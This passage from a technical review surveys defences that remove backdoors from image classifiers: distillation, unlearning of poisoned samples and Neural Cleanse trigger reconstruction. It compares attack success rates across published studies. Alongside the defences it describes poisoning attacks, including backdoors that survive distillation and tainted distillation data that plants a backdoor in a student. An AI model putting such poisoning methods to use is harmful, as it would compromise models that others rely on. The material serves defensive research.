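The distillation loss uses no labels. Without the reset, the student and teacher would be identical and the loss would start at zero. The reset damages both normal and backdoor behaviour, and distillation on clean images then restores the normal behaviour.

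The share of reset weights grows with depth. In ResNet-18, a standard network with eight blocks of layers, it is 1% in the first two blocks, 3% in the next two, 9% in the next two and 27% in the last two. This resets about a fifth of all weights, because the deepest blocks are the largest. The reasoning is that early layers hold low-level features that a student can't easily relearn from a few thousand images. Reversing the schedule lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.59% to 86.30%, which supports this reasoning. But resetting the same share of every layer gave 91.39%, with almost the same ASR, so the exact schedule hardly matters as long as the early layers keep most of their weights.

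Pang and colleagues tested six single-target attacks, training 14 backdoored models for each. Every defence had 2,500 clean images, and all except BCU also had the labels. ANP is a pruning method that removes suspicious neurons.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 accuracy | GTSRB ASR | GTSRB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.18% | 92.74% | 97.48% | 97.91% |
| Fine-tuning | 21.31% | 91.98% | 54.87% | 99.81% |
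| NAD | 11.26% | 91.82% | 31.83% | 99.83% |
| ANP | 1.56% | 90.14% | 16.29% | 95.84% |
| BCU, no labels | 3.74% | 91.59% | 0.54% | 97.05% |

BCU's advantage comes from attacks where fine-tuning fails. Against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning left an ASR of 97.14%, NAD 52.74% and BCU 1.81%. Against the striped SIG trigger on GTSRB, fine-tuning and NAD both left an ASR above 96%, while BCU left 1.59%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where fine-tuning already worked, BCU was no better than fine-tuning or NAD at removing the backdoor.

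BCU's student learns only from the teacher's outputs, without labels, so it can't improve much on the teacher's accuracy. On GTSRB, fine-tuning and NAD, which do use labels, raised accuracy by about two points because the labels gave the model new information.

BCU did worse than plain fine-tuning on WaNet. On CIFAR-10 it left an ASR of 9.86%, against 0.98% for fine-tuning, and doubling the number of clean images raised BCU's ASR to 16.67%. BCU was also less effective against heavy poisoning. When the attacker altered 20% of the training images instead of 10%, the ASR of BadNets after repair rose from 3.0% to 19.3%. Pang and colleagues suggest that a heavily poisoned teacher is biased towards the target class in general, and that distillation transfers this bias to the student.

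They also ran one multi-target test, using an all-to-all version of BadNets with 10% poisoning. BCU cut the ASR from 90.0% to 7.2%, compared with 11.6% for NAD, and kept 90.9% accuracy. A ten-class model with that accuracy and no backdoor should have an ASR of about 1%, so part of the backdoor probably survived.

### Which images the defender can use

Since BCU needs no labels, the images don't have to belong to the model's classes. A CIFAR-10 model has no class for a traffic sign, but its probabilities for the sign still show how it weighs shapes and colours. Pang and colleagues repaired the CIFAR-10 models with three other sets of images: 2,500 from GTSRB, 2,500 from Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs of everyday things), and a more varied set of 20,000 from 1,000 ImageNet classes.

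| Images used for repair | Average ASR | Accuracy | Hardest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.74% | 91.59% | WaNet, 9.86% |
| GTSRB | 17.99% | 82.59% | WaNet, 83.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 15.32% | 91.06% | Blend, 61.75% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 9.71% | 91.99% | WaNet, 22.60% |

The student kept nearly all of its accuracy with everyday photographs, but not with traffic signs, which are too uniform. Variety also helped to remove the backdoor. When the total was fixed at 2,000 images, the ASR tended to fall as the number of classes rose.

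The failures are harder to predict. Tiny-ImageNet was enough to remove BadNets and WaNet but left most of the Blend backdoor in place, and GTSRB did the opposite. Adding more ImageNet pictures raised the ASR for Blend, SIG and WaNet, all of which alter the whole image slightly. Pang and colleagues think, but didn't test directly, that some web pictures contain faint noise similar to these triggers. If so, the teacher's backdoor would respond weakly to those pictures and the student would copy the response.

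Another of their experiments shows that the teacher's soft outputs can carry some of the backdoor. They trained students on only the teacher's top class for each image. With CIFAR-10 images, this lowered the ASR of WaNet from 9.86% to 3.16% and reduced accuracy by about one point. But with Tiny-ImageNet images, it raised the ASR of Blend from 61.75% to 69.48%. A defender who can't measure ASR can't tell whether this method will help, so the safest option is to use images as close as possible to the model's own data.

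### When the defender controls training

A defender who has the poisoned training data, not just a finished model, can use the teacher's mistakes. *NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) reports that when a network trained on poisoned data misclassifies an image with the trigger, such as a dog as a truck, its second choice is usually the true class. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the true class was among the network's top two predictions for more than 80% of triggered images.

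Their method first trains a network $A$ on the poisoned data in the ordinary way. It then trains a network $B$ on the same images, using $A$'s probabilities as targets but leaving out the class $y$ named by each image's label. With raw scores $z_i$,

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j\neq y}\exp(z_j)}, \qquad L = -\sum_{i\neq y} q_i^{A}\log q_i^{B}$$

Suppose $A$ gives the triggered dog 97% for truck, 2% for dog, 0.5% for cat and 0.5% for everything else. The poisoned label is "truck", so the method removes truck and rescales the rest to 67% for dog, 17% for cat and 17% for everything else. $B$ learns from these that the image looks like a dog. On a correctly labelled image, the same step removes the right answer, so this loss alone can't teach $B$ to classify. Huo and Wolter describe the step as continued training, which would explain why $B$ still classifies about 90% of clean images correctly.

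This weakens the backdoor but doesn't remove it. Across six single-target attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 94.43% to about 78%. In the final stage, the two networks train each other on a small labelled clean set. Both learn from the labels. $B$ also learns from $A$'s soft outputs, and $A$ from $B$'s internal features, after which the defender keeps $B$.

With a clean set equal to 5% of the training data, the averages were:

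| Dataset | Method | ASR | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No defence | 94.43% | 14.40% | 91.12% |
| | NAD | 11.97% | 65.62% | 86.90% |
| | NT-ML | 3.30% | 74.34% | 88.02% |
| GTSRB | No defence | 77.82% | 26.10% | 96.98% |
| | NAD | 25.06% | 68.86% | 96.96% |
| | NT-ML | 3.79% | 82.92% | 96.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | No defence | 83.88% | 11.95% | 71.57% |
| | NAD | 3.34% | 46.55% | 60.81% |
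| | NT-ML | 3.88% | 52.81% | 66.30% |

Few papers on distillation report robust accuracy, but it affects how to interpret the results here. A ten-class model that classifies 74% of triggered images correctly should assign about 2.9% of them to the target class by ordinary error, so NT-ML's average ASR of 3.30% on CIFAR-10 is close to the best possible. Narcissus, a recent clean-label attack, was an exception, with a remaining ASR of 8.96%, roughly three times what ordinary errors would explain. Refool's ASR fell to 3.62%, but the model classified only 43.67% of the triggered images correctly, probably because the added reflection hides much of the picture.

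In the final stage, $A$ and $B$ need to teach each other. When only $B$ learned, with $A$ as a fixed teacher, accuracy stayed high but so did the ASR. BCU also distils from a backdoored teacher on clean images and gets a low ASR, but it resets part of the student first. This suggests that the reset accounts for much of BCU's reduction in ASR.

NT-ML requires more of the defender than BCU does. The defender must control the training run and have the poisoned dataset and labels for the clean set. The extra training of $B$ runs for a third as many epochs as ordinary training, and each epoch takes about twice as long. Huo and Wolter chose their two loss weights by measuring how well the defence worked on these attacks, but then used the same weights throughout.

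### Distilling into a smaller model

Companies often distil a large downloaded model into a small one that can run on a phone or in a car. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) try to remove the backdoor during this compression. Their student is a new network that learns from the teacher's internal features and often has a different design.

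Starting with a new student isn't enough to remove the backdoors planted by two attacks, one targeting feature distillation and the other targeting transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a trained model to a new task. After ordinary feature distillation, these attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of 49% to 96% in the students. A third attack had an ASR of only 6% to 24%.

Their method, RobustKD, rests on an observation about backdoored models: their feature values vary more than those of clean models, by at least 30% in these experiments. The defender adds an adjustable correction $p \cdot m$ to the teacher's features $F$, where $p$ has the same shape as $F$ and $m$ controls the size of the correction. The defender then chooses the correction to minimise

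$$L = \text{Var}(F + p \cdot m) + H\big(y,\; B(F + p \cdot m)\big)$$

where $B$ is the teacher's final layer. The first term reduces the variation and the second keeps the corrected features useful for classifying labelled clean images. The student then learns from the corrected features.

Across four datasets, RobustKD left an ASR of 0.7% to 10.5%, and its students were about one to six points less accurate than those trained by ordinary distillation. The ASR reached 13.3% when teacher and student had similar designs, and 19.4% when the attacker anticipated the defence and kept the variation low.

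There are two reasons to treat these numbers with caution. First, the published algorithm sets $m$ by measuring accuracy and ASR after each round and stopping when both settle, but a defender without the trigger can't measure ASR. They could fix $m$ in advance, and Chen and colleagues report that the method still removed at least 70% of the backdoor across the values they tried, but that is much weaker than the main result. Second, several of their ordinary students score exactly 100% on GTSRB, above a teacher with 98.57%, which is implausible for a test set of 12,630 photographs.

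### Several untrusted teachers

A defender who can obtain several models for the same task may not need to trust any of them. If different attackers used different triggers, an image with one trigger should fool one model while the others still classify it correctly.

*Backdoor Defense via Aggregation of Outsourced Models using Multi-Stage Knowledge Distillation* (Heydari, Mansouri and Mahmoudi-Aznaveh, 2025) tests distillation from seven backdoored models. Each model had its own trigger, but all seven shared one target class, and for CIFAR-10 three of the triggers were deliberately similar. The defender trains an intermediate network on labelled clean images (4,000 for CIFAR-10), using both the labels and the average of the seven models' raw scores. A smaller student then learns from the intermediate network in the same way.

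The obvious alternative is to keep all seven models and let them vote. The CIFAR-10 results, averaged over the seven triggers, favour voting:

| Model | ASR | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without any attack | 2.9% | 76.7% | 85.3% |
| Seven models, averaged scores | 12.0% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Seven models, majority vote | 5.1% | 76.9% | 83.1% |
| Intermediate network | 2.6% | 60.3% | 68.6% |
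| Final student | 5.4% | 58.2% | 66.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 2.6% is for the intermediate network. The final student has about the same ASR as the majority vote and is 16 points less accurate. Its ASR is close to the 4.6% that ordinary errors would produce at 58.2% robust accuracy, so distillation may well have removed the backdoors, but the student is too inaccurate for this to help much. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, the student reached 98.9% accuracy and an ASR of 0.1%, compared with 5.6% for the majority vote.

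It's also unclear how much the seven teachers contributed, because the experiments don't include a network trained on the 4,000 clean images alone. In the NAD experiments, networks trained from scratch on 2,500 images, with different designs and settings, were only a few points less accurate than this student. The student's clear advantage is its smaller size, with 2.8 million parameters instead of 57 million for the seven voting models.

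### When there are no real images

A defender with no images can train another network, called a generator, to produce them. The generator learns to make images on which the student's output still differs from the teacher's, so that each batch teaches the student something new. These images needn't look real.

This is a bad way to remove a backdoor when used alone. As the student learns the teacher's normal behaviour, the remaining differences between the two models include the response to the trigger, and the generator pushes the student towards copying that too. *DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on many patch triggers. The students had an average ASR of 50%, and up to 98% for some triggers. Distilling with images reconstructed from the teacher to resemble its training data gave similar results. BCU avoids this problem because it uses real images that rarely activate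 the backdoor.

DHBE therefore trains the student towards two goals at once. Write $z_T(x)$ and $z_S(x)$ for the raw scores of teacher and student, $G$ for the image generator, and $P$ for a second generator that produces small patches. Both generators turn random numbers ($u$ and $v$) into pixels. The first objective measures disagreement with the teacher:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_u \big\| z_T(G(u)) - z_S(G(u)) \big\|_1$$

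The second measures how much a patch, pasted at a random position, changes the student's answer:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{u,v} \big\| z_S(G(u)) - z_S(G(u) + P(v)) \big\|_1$$

The student minimises $D + \lambda R$, with $\lambda = 0.1$. Meanwhile $G$ tries to increase $D$ and $P$ tries to increase $R$. Each round has three parts:

1. Generate images and patches, and update the student three times to reduce $D + \lambda R$.
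2. Update $G$ to find images on which teacher and student disagree more.
3. Update $P$ to find patches that change the student's answers more.

The student starts as a copy of the teacher, including its backdoor. Unlike BCU, this method doesn't need a reset, because $R$ gives the student something to correct from the first step. If the backdoor makes the student sensitive to a small patch, $P$ should find a patch that exploits that sensitivity, and the student then learns to ignore it. The process took about six hours on one graphics card.

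Yan and colleagues tested three patch attacks at three sizes on CIFAR-10, always with "truck" as the target. DHBE lowered the average ASR from 87.31% to 1.59% and accuracy from 94.95% to 94.27%. NAD, which had 2,000 labelled clean images, left an ASR of 3.60% and an accuracy of 90.62%. DHBE did less well on harder datasets. With a 5×5 patch on Mini-ImageNet, it lowered the ASR from 99.15% to 2.60%, but accuracy dropped by four points. With a 3×3 patch on a set of 100 faces, it left an ASR of 6.49%.

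They also pasted the BadNets trigger into each test image several times, to see whether a weakened backdoor would respond to a stronger signal. These are average ASRs over the three patch sizes:

| Repair | One trigger | Four | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.24% | 31.14% | 60.50% |
| NAD | 3.57% | 40.11% | 62.24% |
| DHBE | 0.05% | 0.28% | 1.20% |

All three repairs look successful when an image contains one trigger. Repeating the trigger within the image shows that fine-tuning and NAD had only made the backdoor less sensitive. The difference between the methods can't be due to the patches covering part of the image, since DHBE's student classified the same images almost perfectly.

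The main limitation is that $P$ only makes small patches. Yan and colleagues assume that a trigger changes an image much less than the difference between two classes, measured by summing the changes to all pixel values. A 5×5 colour patch can change a CIFAR-10 image by at most 75 on this scale, and the typical distance between cats and dogs, the closest pair of classes, is about 283. But a second picture blended over the whole image at 20% opacity can change it by up to 614. The student is never trained to resist a change like that, and the main tests include no Blend or WaNet attacks. The tests also all use a single target class. $R$ doesn't depend on the target, because it penalises any change in the answer, so DHBE might also work against several patches with different targets, but the published experiments don't show whether it does.

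### When students inherit a backdoor

Most ordinary backdoors don't survive distillation into a new student on clean images. The largest recent test, in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. BadNets, Blend, WaNet and Refool had an ASR of 96% to 100% in the teachers and below 1% in the students. The students were about as accurate as those distilled from a teacher with no backdoor.

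Students can, however, inherit a backdoor from clean images when it is tied to patterns that already occur in ordinary images. The same paper presents one such backdoor, which students inherited with an ASR of 95% to 99%. The clean images activate the teacher's backdoor, so the main assumption behind BCU fails. Students distilled on a different collection of photographs, or on synthetic pictures, still had ASRs of 95% or more.

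Leaving out images of the target class did stop the transfer. In a 50-class test, the ASR was at least 94% when the distillation images included that class and zero when they didn't. This is hard to use as a defence, because the defender usually doesn't know the target class and also needs the student to recognise it. A student that never sees a class may also rarely predict it, which would lower the ASR whether or not the backdoor had transferred.

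Tainted distillation data can create a backdoor in the student even when the teacher is clean. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* for an attacker who can add images to the distillation data. On CIFAR-10, the student's ASR was above 90% for most versions of the attack, with little loss of clean accuracy. It was still about 75% when the attacker altered 10% of the images in one class, which is about 1% of the whole training set. The tests cover only one source class and one target class.

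Ordinary poisoning of the same data was much easier to stop. When the student learned only from the clean teacher's outputs and ignored the labels, its ASR fell almost to zero, because the teacher gave triggered images their true classes. Ignoring the labels didn't stop the new attack. Ma and colleagues propose several safeguards, none of which they tested:

- keep records of where each distillation image came from
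- reject images if small changes to them alter the teacher's answer
- look for groups of similar images that the teacher assigns to an unrelated class
- screen the data for a repeated trigger

The first matters most for the methods in this section. BCU can use any unlabelled pictures, so it is tempting to collect them from the web, where an attacker may have planted some.

Attackers can also prepare a teacher so that its backdoor survives distillation, as in the distillation attack used to test RobustKD. *BackWeak* reports that such a backdoor can pass to students of many designs through standard distillation, even when the attacker knows neither the student's design nor the defender's data. Preparing the teacher also took less work than in earlier attacks. A new student trained on trusted images may therefore still inherit a backdoor if the teacher came from an unknown source.

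*BackWeak* also casts doubt on some earlier reports that students inherit backdoors. Many of the triggers in those studies are strong enough to fool models that never had a backdoor, so a high ASR in the student may come from the trigger itself rather than the teacher. A student distilled from a clean teacher gives the baseline. If its ASR is just as high, replacing the teacher won't help, and the defender has to make the student resistant to the trigger.

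## Unlearning poisoned samples or a reconstructed trigger

Unlike distillation, unlearning needs images that activate the backdoor. The defender can look for them in the training data or make them by reconstructing a trigger from the model.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

A defender who controls training can find poisoned images by watching how quickly the network learns them. The trigger is an easier cue than the rest of the image, so the network learns it first. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks. The average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones in every case, and for six of the attacks the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

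Ranking images by loss isn't enough, because the network soon learns many clean images well too. After 20 epochs of ordinary training under a BadNets attack, only 26% of the 500 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss were poisoned. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) widens the gap before it picks any images out:

1. Train for 20 epochs with a loss that stops the network from fitting ordinary images too closely.
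2. Set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10.
3. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to restore accuracy. The network learns the backdoor fully here.
4. For the last 20 epochs, use a very low learning rate to raise the loss on the isolated images while lowering it on the rest.

Writing $\ell$ for the cross-entropy loss on one image, the first step minimises

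$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell\,\big]$$

with $\gamma = 0.5$. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the labelled class a probability of about 61%. Above that point, the image trains normally. Below it, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images therefore hover around the threshold, while poisoned ones drop well below it because the network learns them so fast. With this loss, every isolated image in the BadNets tests was poisoned, on all three datasets.

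The last step minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}[\ell]$$

This can work even though most of the poisoned images are still in the training data. At a 10% poisoning rate, CIFAR-10 has 5,000 poisoned images, and 4,500 of them stay in "the rest". But the loss averages each group separately, so the 500 isolated images have the same total weight as the other 49,500. The missed images make up only 9% of their group, so unlearning the backdoor has about eleven times the weight of learning it.

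At 50% poisoning, that advantage shrinks to about two to one, and at 70% to 1.4 to one. ABL's results worsened as the advantage shrank. At 50%, it left an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% for BadNets and 27% for Blend. At 70%, the ASR was still 5% for BadNets but rose to 62% for Blend.

Deleting the isolated images is much less effective. When Li and colleagues removed the same 500 images and retrained from scratch, the ASR was still 100%. Shuffling the labels of those images left it at 99.98%.

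These are the main CIFAR-10 results at 10% poisoning. The Dynamic attack uses a different trigger for each image. The average also includes four attacks that target the network's internal features.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, NAD | ASR, ABL | Clean accuracy, ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 3.56% | 3.04% | 86.11% |
| Trojan | 100% | 18.16% | 3.81% | 87.46% |
| Blend | 100% | 4.56% | 16.23% | 84.06% |
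| Dynamic | 100% | 22.50% | 18.46% | 85.34% |
| SIG | 99.46% | 1.92% | 0.09% | 88.27% |
| Clean-label | 99.83% | 16.11% | 0% | 89.03% |
| Average of ten attacks | 97.73% | 20.40% | 7.69% | 84.76% |

The defense was also weak against Blend on the other datasets, with an ASR of 24.59% on GTSRB and 21.42% on a subset of ImageNet. The researchers suspect that clean photographs can contain patterns like the blended picture, which makes the poisoned images harder to isolate and unlearn.

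Some of ABL's attack success rates (ASR) are suspiciously low. A ten-class model with 88% accuracy and no backdoor should misclassify about 1.3% of triggered images as the target class through ordinary error, but ABL's rates were 0.09% for SIG and 0% for the clean-label attack. Raising the loss on a triggered cat image labelled "airplane" trains the network not to output "airplane", but doesn't train it to output "cat". The repaired models may have learned to avoid "airplane" whenever the trigger is present, in which case they would also misclassify a real airplane that carried it. Robust accuracy would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only ASR and clean accuracy.

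### When the defender finds only some of the poison

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) study a defender who has found only some of the poisoned images. They call the task corrective unlearning to distinguish it from unlearning for privacy, where people specify exactly which data they want removed. The gold standard in privacy work is to delete that data and retrain from scratch. This fails with poisoned data because the retrained model learns the backdoor again from the images nobody found.

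In their main test, they painted a few white pixels on 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 1% of the training set, and gave them all the same wrong label. They then flagged between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images for each method to use, with no clean images flagged by mistake. Retraining did not improve robust accuracy when fewer than 80% were flagged. Even at 80%, 100 poisoned images remain, which is 0.2% of the data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also says that retraining is not a gold standard in this setting.

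Only one method worked with few images. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) does no training at all. It estimates how important each weight $\theta_i$ is to the flagged images ($I_i^{\text{flag}}$) and to the training set as a whole ($I_i$), then shrinks the weights that matter far more to the flagged images:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{I_i}{I_i^{\text{flag}}},\,1\right)\theta_i \quad \text{if } I_i^{\text{flag}} > c\,I_i$$

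Suppose $c = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$. A weight that is 40 times as important to the flagged images as to the whole training set shrinks to a fortieth of its value, and one that is five times as important doesn't change. The missed images can't restore the backdoor, because the network never trains on them again. They also have little effect on $I_i$, which averages over the whole training set.

SSD removed the backdoor when the defender had found only 50 of the 500 poisoned images, but it lowered clean accuracy by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. It seems to work because the backdoor depends on a small number of weights, some with an importance ratio of around 800. When the researchers instead mixed up the labels of two classes, with no trigger, the highest ratio was below 200 and SSD failed completely.

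Another method in the comparison, SCRUB, trains the model to move away from its original answers on the flagged images. It did badly on CIFAR-10 but well on a medical dataset with two classes. When there are only two classes, moving away from the wrong answer means moving toward the right one. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the model could move toward any of the other nine. ABL's reverse training has the same limitation.

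*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reduces SSD's damage with two changes. It measures importance in a way that produces fewer extreme values, because a misjudged ratio can shrink a weight the model needs. It also chooses the strength of the repair by checking how the model classifies the poisoned images already found. A backdoored model gives those images the attacker's labels, so when its accuracy on those labels falls, it has started to forget the backdoor. This check gives the defender a measure similar to ASR, which a defender with only clean images can't get.

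Across tests in which the defender had found anything from a single poisoned image to all of them, the averages were:

| Method | Poison healed | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the found images | 40.68% | – |
| SSD | 83.41% | 5.68 points |
| Potion | 93.72% | 1.41 points |

"Healed" means that the model gives triggered images their true class.

A defender can also try to find the rest of the poisoned training images. *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from as little as one test image affected by the backdoor, such as a mistake noticed after deployment. It estimates which training images were responsible for the model's answer, and the defender retrains without them. The method beat five others at detecting poison, but retraining still works only if the defender finds nearly all of it.

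### When the defender flags the wrong images

Real filters also flag clean images. *Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning* (Aramandla, 2024), a Cambridge master's thesis, tested how such errors affect unlearning on CIFAR-10 with four attacks: two blended patterns, a faint 8×8 patch and a trigger hidden in the image's frequencies. The number of flagged images always equalled the number of poisoned ones, but some of the flagged images were clean. For example, at 10% poisoning with 80% correct flags, the defender flags 4,000 poisoned images and 1,000 clean ones, and misses 1,000 poisoned images.

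The table gives the ASR after repair, averaged over the four attacks. PSS alternates between raising the loss on flagged images and training on the others. It is named after the "poisoned sample sensitivity" that its own detector relies on.

| Poisoning rate | Correct flags | Retraining | PSS | SSD | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 7% | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 80% | 72% | 97% | 13% | 3% |
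| 10% | 50% | 94% | 98% | 54% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 97% | 98% | 55% | 51% |
| 1% | 100% | 12% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 80% | 51% | 87% | 32% | 64% |
| 1% | 50% | 82% | 93% | 47% | 82% |
| 1% | 20% | 91% | 92% | 47% | 93% |

All four methods did fairly well when every flag was correct. Retraining and PSS failed when a fifth of the flags were wrong. ABL looks far more tolerant of wrong flags at 10% poisoning, but some of its low attack success rates came from damaged models. In three of the eight tests with 80% or 50% correct flags, clean accuracy fell from about 90% to between 54% and 76%.

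Aramandla concludes that ABL still works at 10% poisoning when only 20% of the flagged samples are actually poisoned. The results support this for the two blended triggers, where the attack success rate was 2% and 7%, but not for the patch and frequency triggers, where it was 98% and 96%.

ABL did much worse at 1% poisoning. With only a fifth of the flags wrong, the average ASR was still 64%. One explanation in the thesis is that 400 poisoned images are too few to unlearn from. Too little training may also be a reason, because ABL needed more epochs when more of the flags were wrong. But clean accuracy sometimes fell in later epochs, and a defender with unreliable flags has no good way to tell when to stop training.

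SSD's results here are also weaker than those of Goel and colleagues, who tested only a small patch and no false flags. With 10% poisoning and half the flags false, SSD still worked against the patch (4% attack success) but failed against the checkerboard blend and the frequency trigger (100% each). The thesis can't separate the effect of false flags from that of missed poisoned images, because every false flag also means a missed poisoned image. It also tuned the methods for each attack, which a real defender couldn't do, so these figures may be optimistic.

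### When the defender finds all of it

Unlearning can fail even when every poisoned image is known. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods with access to all the poisoned images and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. No method removed every type of poison.

The image tests in that paper don't include a trigger, so they provide less evidence about backdoors than the title suggests. In one, subtle changes to 1.5% of CIFAR-10 make the model misclassify particular test images. In another, the poison lowers accuracy on all test images. In a third, it leaves only a hidden statistical trace. The only test with a trigger uses a language model that classifies film reviews.

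Reverse training, which raises the loss on the poisoned images, had unpredictable results. It helped against the targeted poison and the hidden trace. Against the poison that lowers overall accuracy, it reduced the model to 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing. Ordinary training on the remaining images reached 87.7% accuracy against that poison, close to the 89.2% from retraining, but it usually failed against the other two types.

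Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. Poisoned images move the model's weights further than clean ones do, so a short repair may not fully undo the change. The change may also lie in directions in which training on clean images hardly moves the weights, so the defender would have to use the poisoned images to reverse it. Experiments with simple linear models supported both explanations. The second would help explain why plain fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place, and why ABL can succeed with a few hundred poisoned images.

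*MUBox* (2025) also assumes that the defender has identified the poison, and it does test image backdoors. It found that success varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. Attackers can abuse deletion requests to activate a backdoor, a risk covered by *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) and the survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024).

### Neural Cleanse: reconstructing the trigger

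A defender who has only the finished model and a set of clean images can't search for poisoned ones, but *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) showed how to reconstruct a trigger from the model. Making a model classify every image as "airplane" normally takes large changes to the images. If the model has a backdoor to "airplane", a small patch is enough. So the defender can search for the smallest patch that works for each class and check whether one is much smaller than the rest.

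The method describes a trigger with a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the colours, and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The stamped image is

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

Where the mask is 0 the image doesn't change, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each class $t$, the defender solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell\big(t, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)\big] + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

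The first term makes the model classify stamped clean images as $t$. The second keeps the mask small by penalizing the sum of its values, which for a solid patch is the number of pixels covered. The search adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

The defender now has one mask size $s_t$ for each class. To find outliers, Neural Cleanse takes the median of the sizes, then the median distance from that median (MAD), and computes an anomaly index:

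$$\text{index}_t = \frac{|s_t - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}$$

It flags any class with an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median. The constant 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the mask sizes are normally distributed.

Suppose the ten mask sizes are 12, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The median is 69 and the MAD is 6.5. The class with size 12 gets an index of $57/9.64 = 5.9$, so the method flags it. The class with size 60 gets 0.9.

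Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, four with BadNets and two face-recognition models with the Trojan attack. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models were below 2. The method also flagged some classes that were not backdoor targets, including 23 of the 1,283 people in one face dataset. Repairing those classes as well lowered accuracy by less than one point.

The method can miss large triggers, because their masks are no smaller than those of ordinary classes. On GTSRB, where images are 32 pixels wide, it failed to detect a white square more than 14 pixels wide. The search also takes longer with more classes. On the face dataset, it took 5.2 hours on a 2019-era graphics card. This fell to 1.3 hours when the defender ran a short search first and finished it only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample of others.

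### Retraining on the reconstructed trigger

To remove the backdoor, Neural Cleanse takes 10% of the original clean training data, stamps the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model for one epoch. This teaches the model to classify images correctly even when they carry the trigger.

The table compares this with the same training without any trigger and with training that uses the attacker's real trigger. For the PubFig faces, the researchers used all of the training data because there was so little of it.

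| Model | ASR before | ASR, clean images only | ASR, reconstructed trigger | ASR, real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 93.37% | 0.57% | 0.29% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 95.69% | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| YouTube faces | 97.20% | 95.10% | 6.70% | 0% |
| PubFig faces | 97.03% | 93.30% | 6.09% | 1.41% |
| Trojan square | 99.90% | 10.91% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Trojan watermark | 97.60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

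One epoch of fine-tuning on clean images alone barely weakened the backdoors in the four BadNets models, so the improvement there came from the reconstructed trigger. In the Trojan models, most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. Accuracy fell most on GTSRB, by 3.6 points, but it fell by 4.5 points there when training used no trigger, so the stamped images did not cause the loss.

The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to match the real one closely. For BadNets, it appeared in the right place and was slightly smaller, with a mask of 14.7 pixels on GTSRB compared with 16 for the real trigger. For the Trojan square, it appeared in a different place, with a mask of 311 pixels compared with 3,481. The search finds the easiest way to activate the backdoor, which may differ from the attacker's trigger.

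Because of that difference, a defender who tests a repaired model only with the reconstructed trigger can wrongly conclude that it is nearly safe. Wang and colleagues also tried removing the neurons that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. On the Trojan square model, this cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

Removing several triggers with the same target class takes several rounds of searching and retraining. The researchers planted nine white-square triggers in a GTSRB model, each in a different position and all with the same target. The first search found only one of them. After three rounds, every trigger had an ASR below 5%.

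A defender who never saw the poisoned data can also use ABL's reverse training by first reconstructing the trigger. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* used Neural Cleanse and 500 clean CIFAR-10 images to produce 500 trigger patterns, then raised the loss on them. ASR fell from 100% to 0.12% for BadNets, 1.17% for Blend and 3.21% for SIG. The paper also reports an ASR of 5.33% and an accuracy of 79.78% for Trojan, but it gives the same two numbers elsewhere for a different attack, so they may be a copying error.

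### Reconstructing more than one patch

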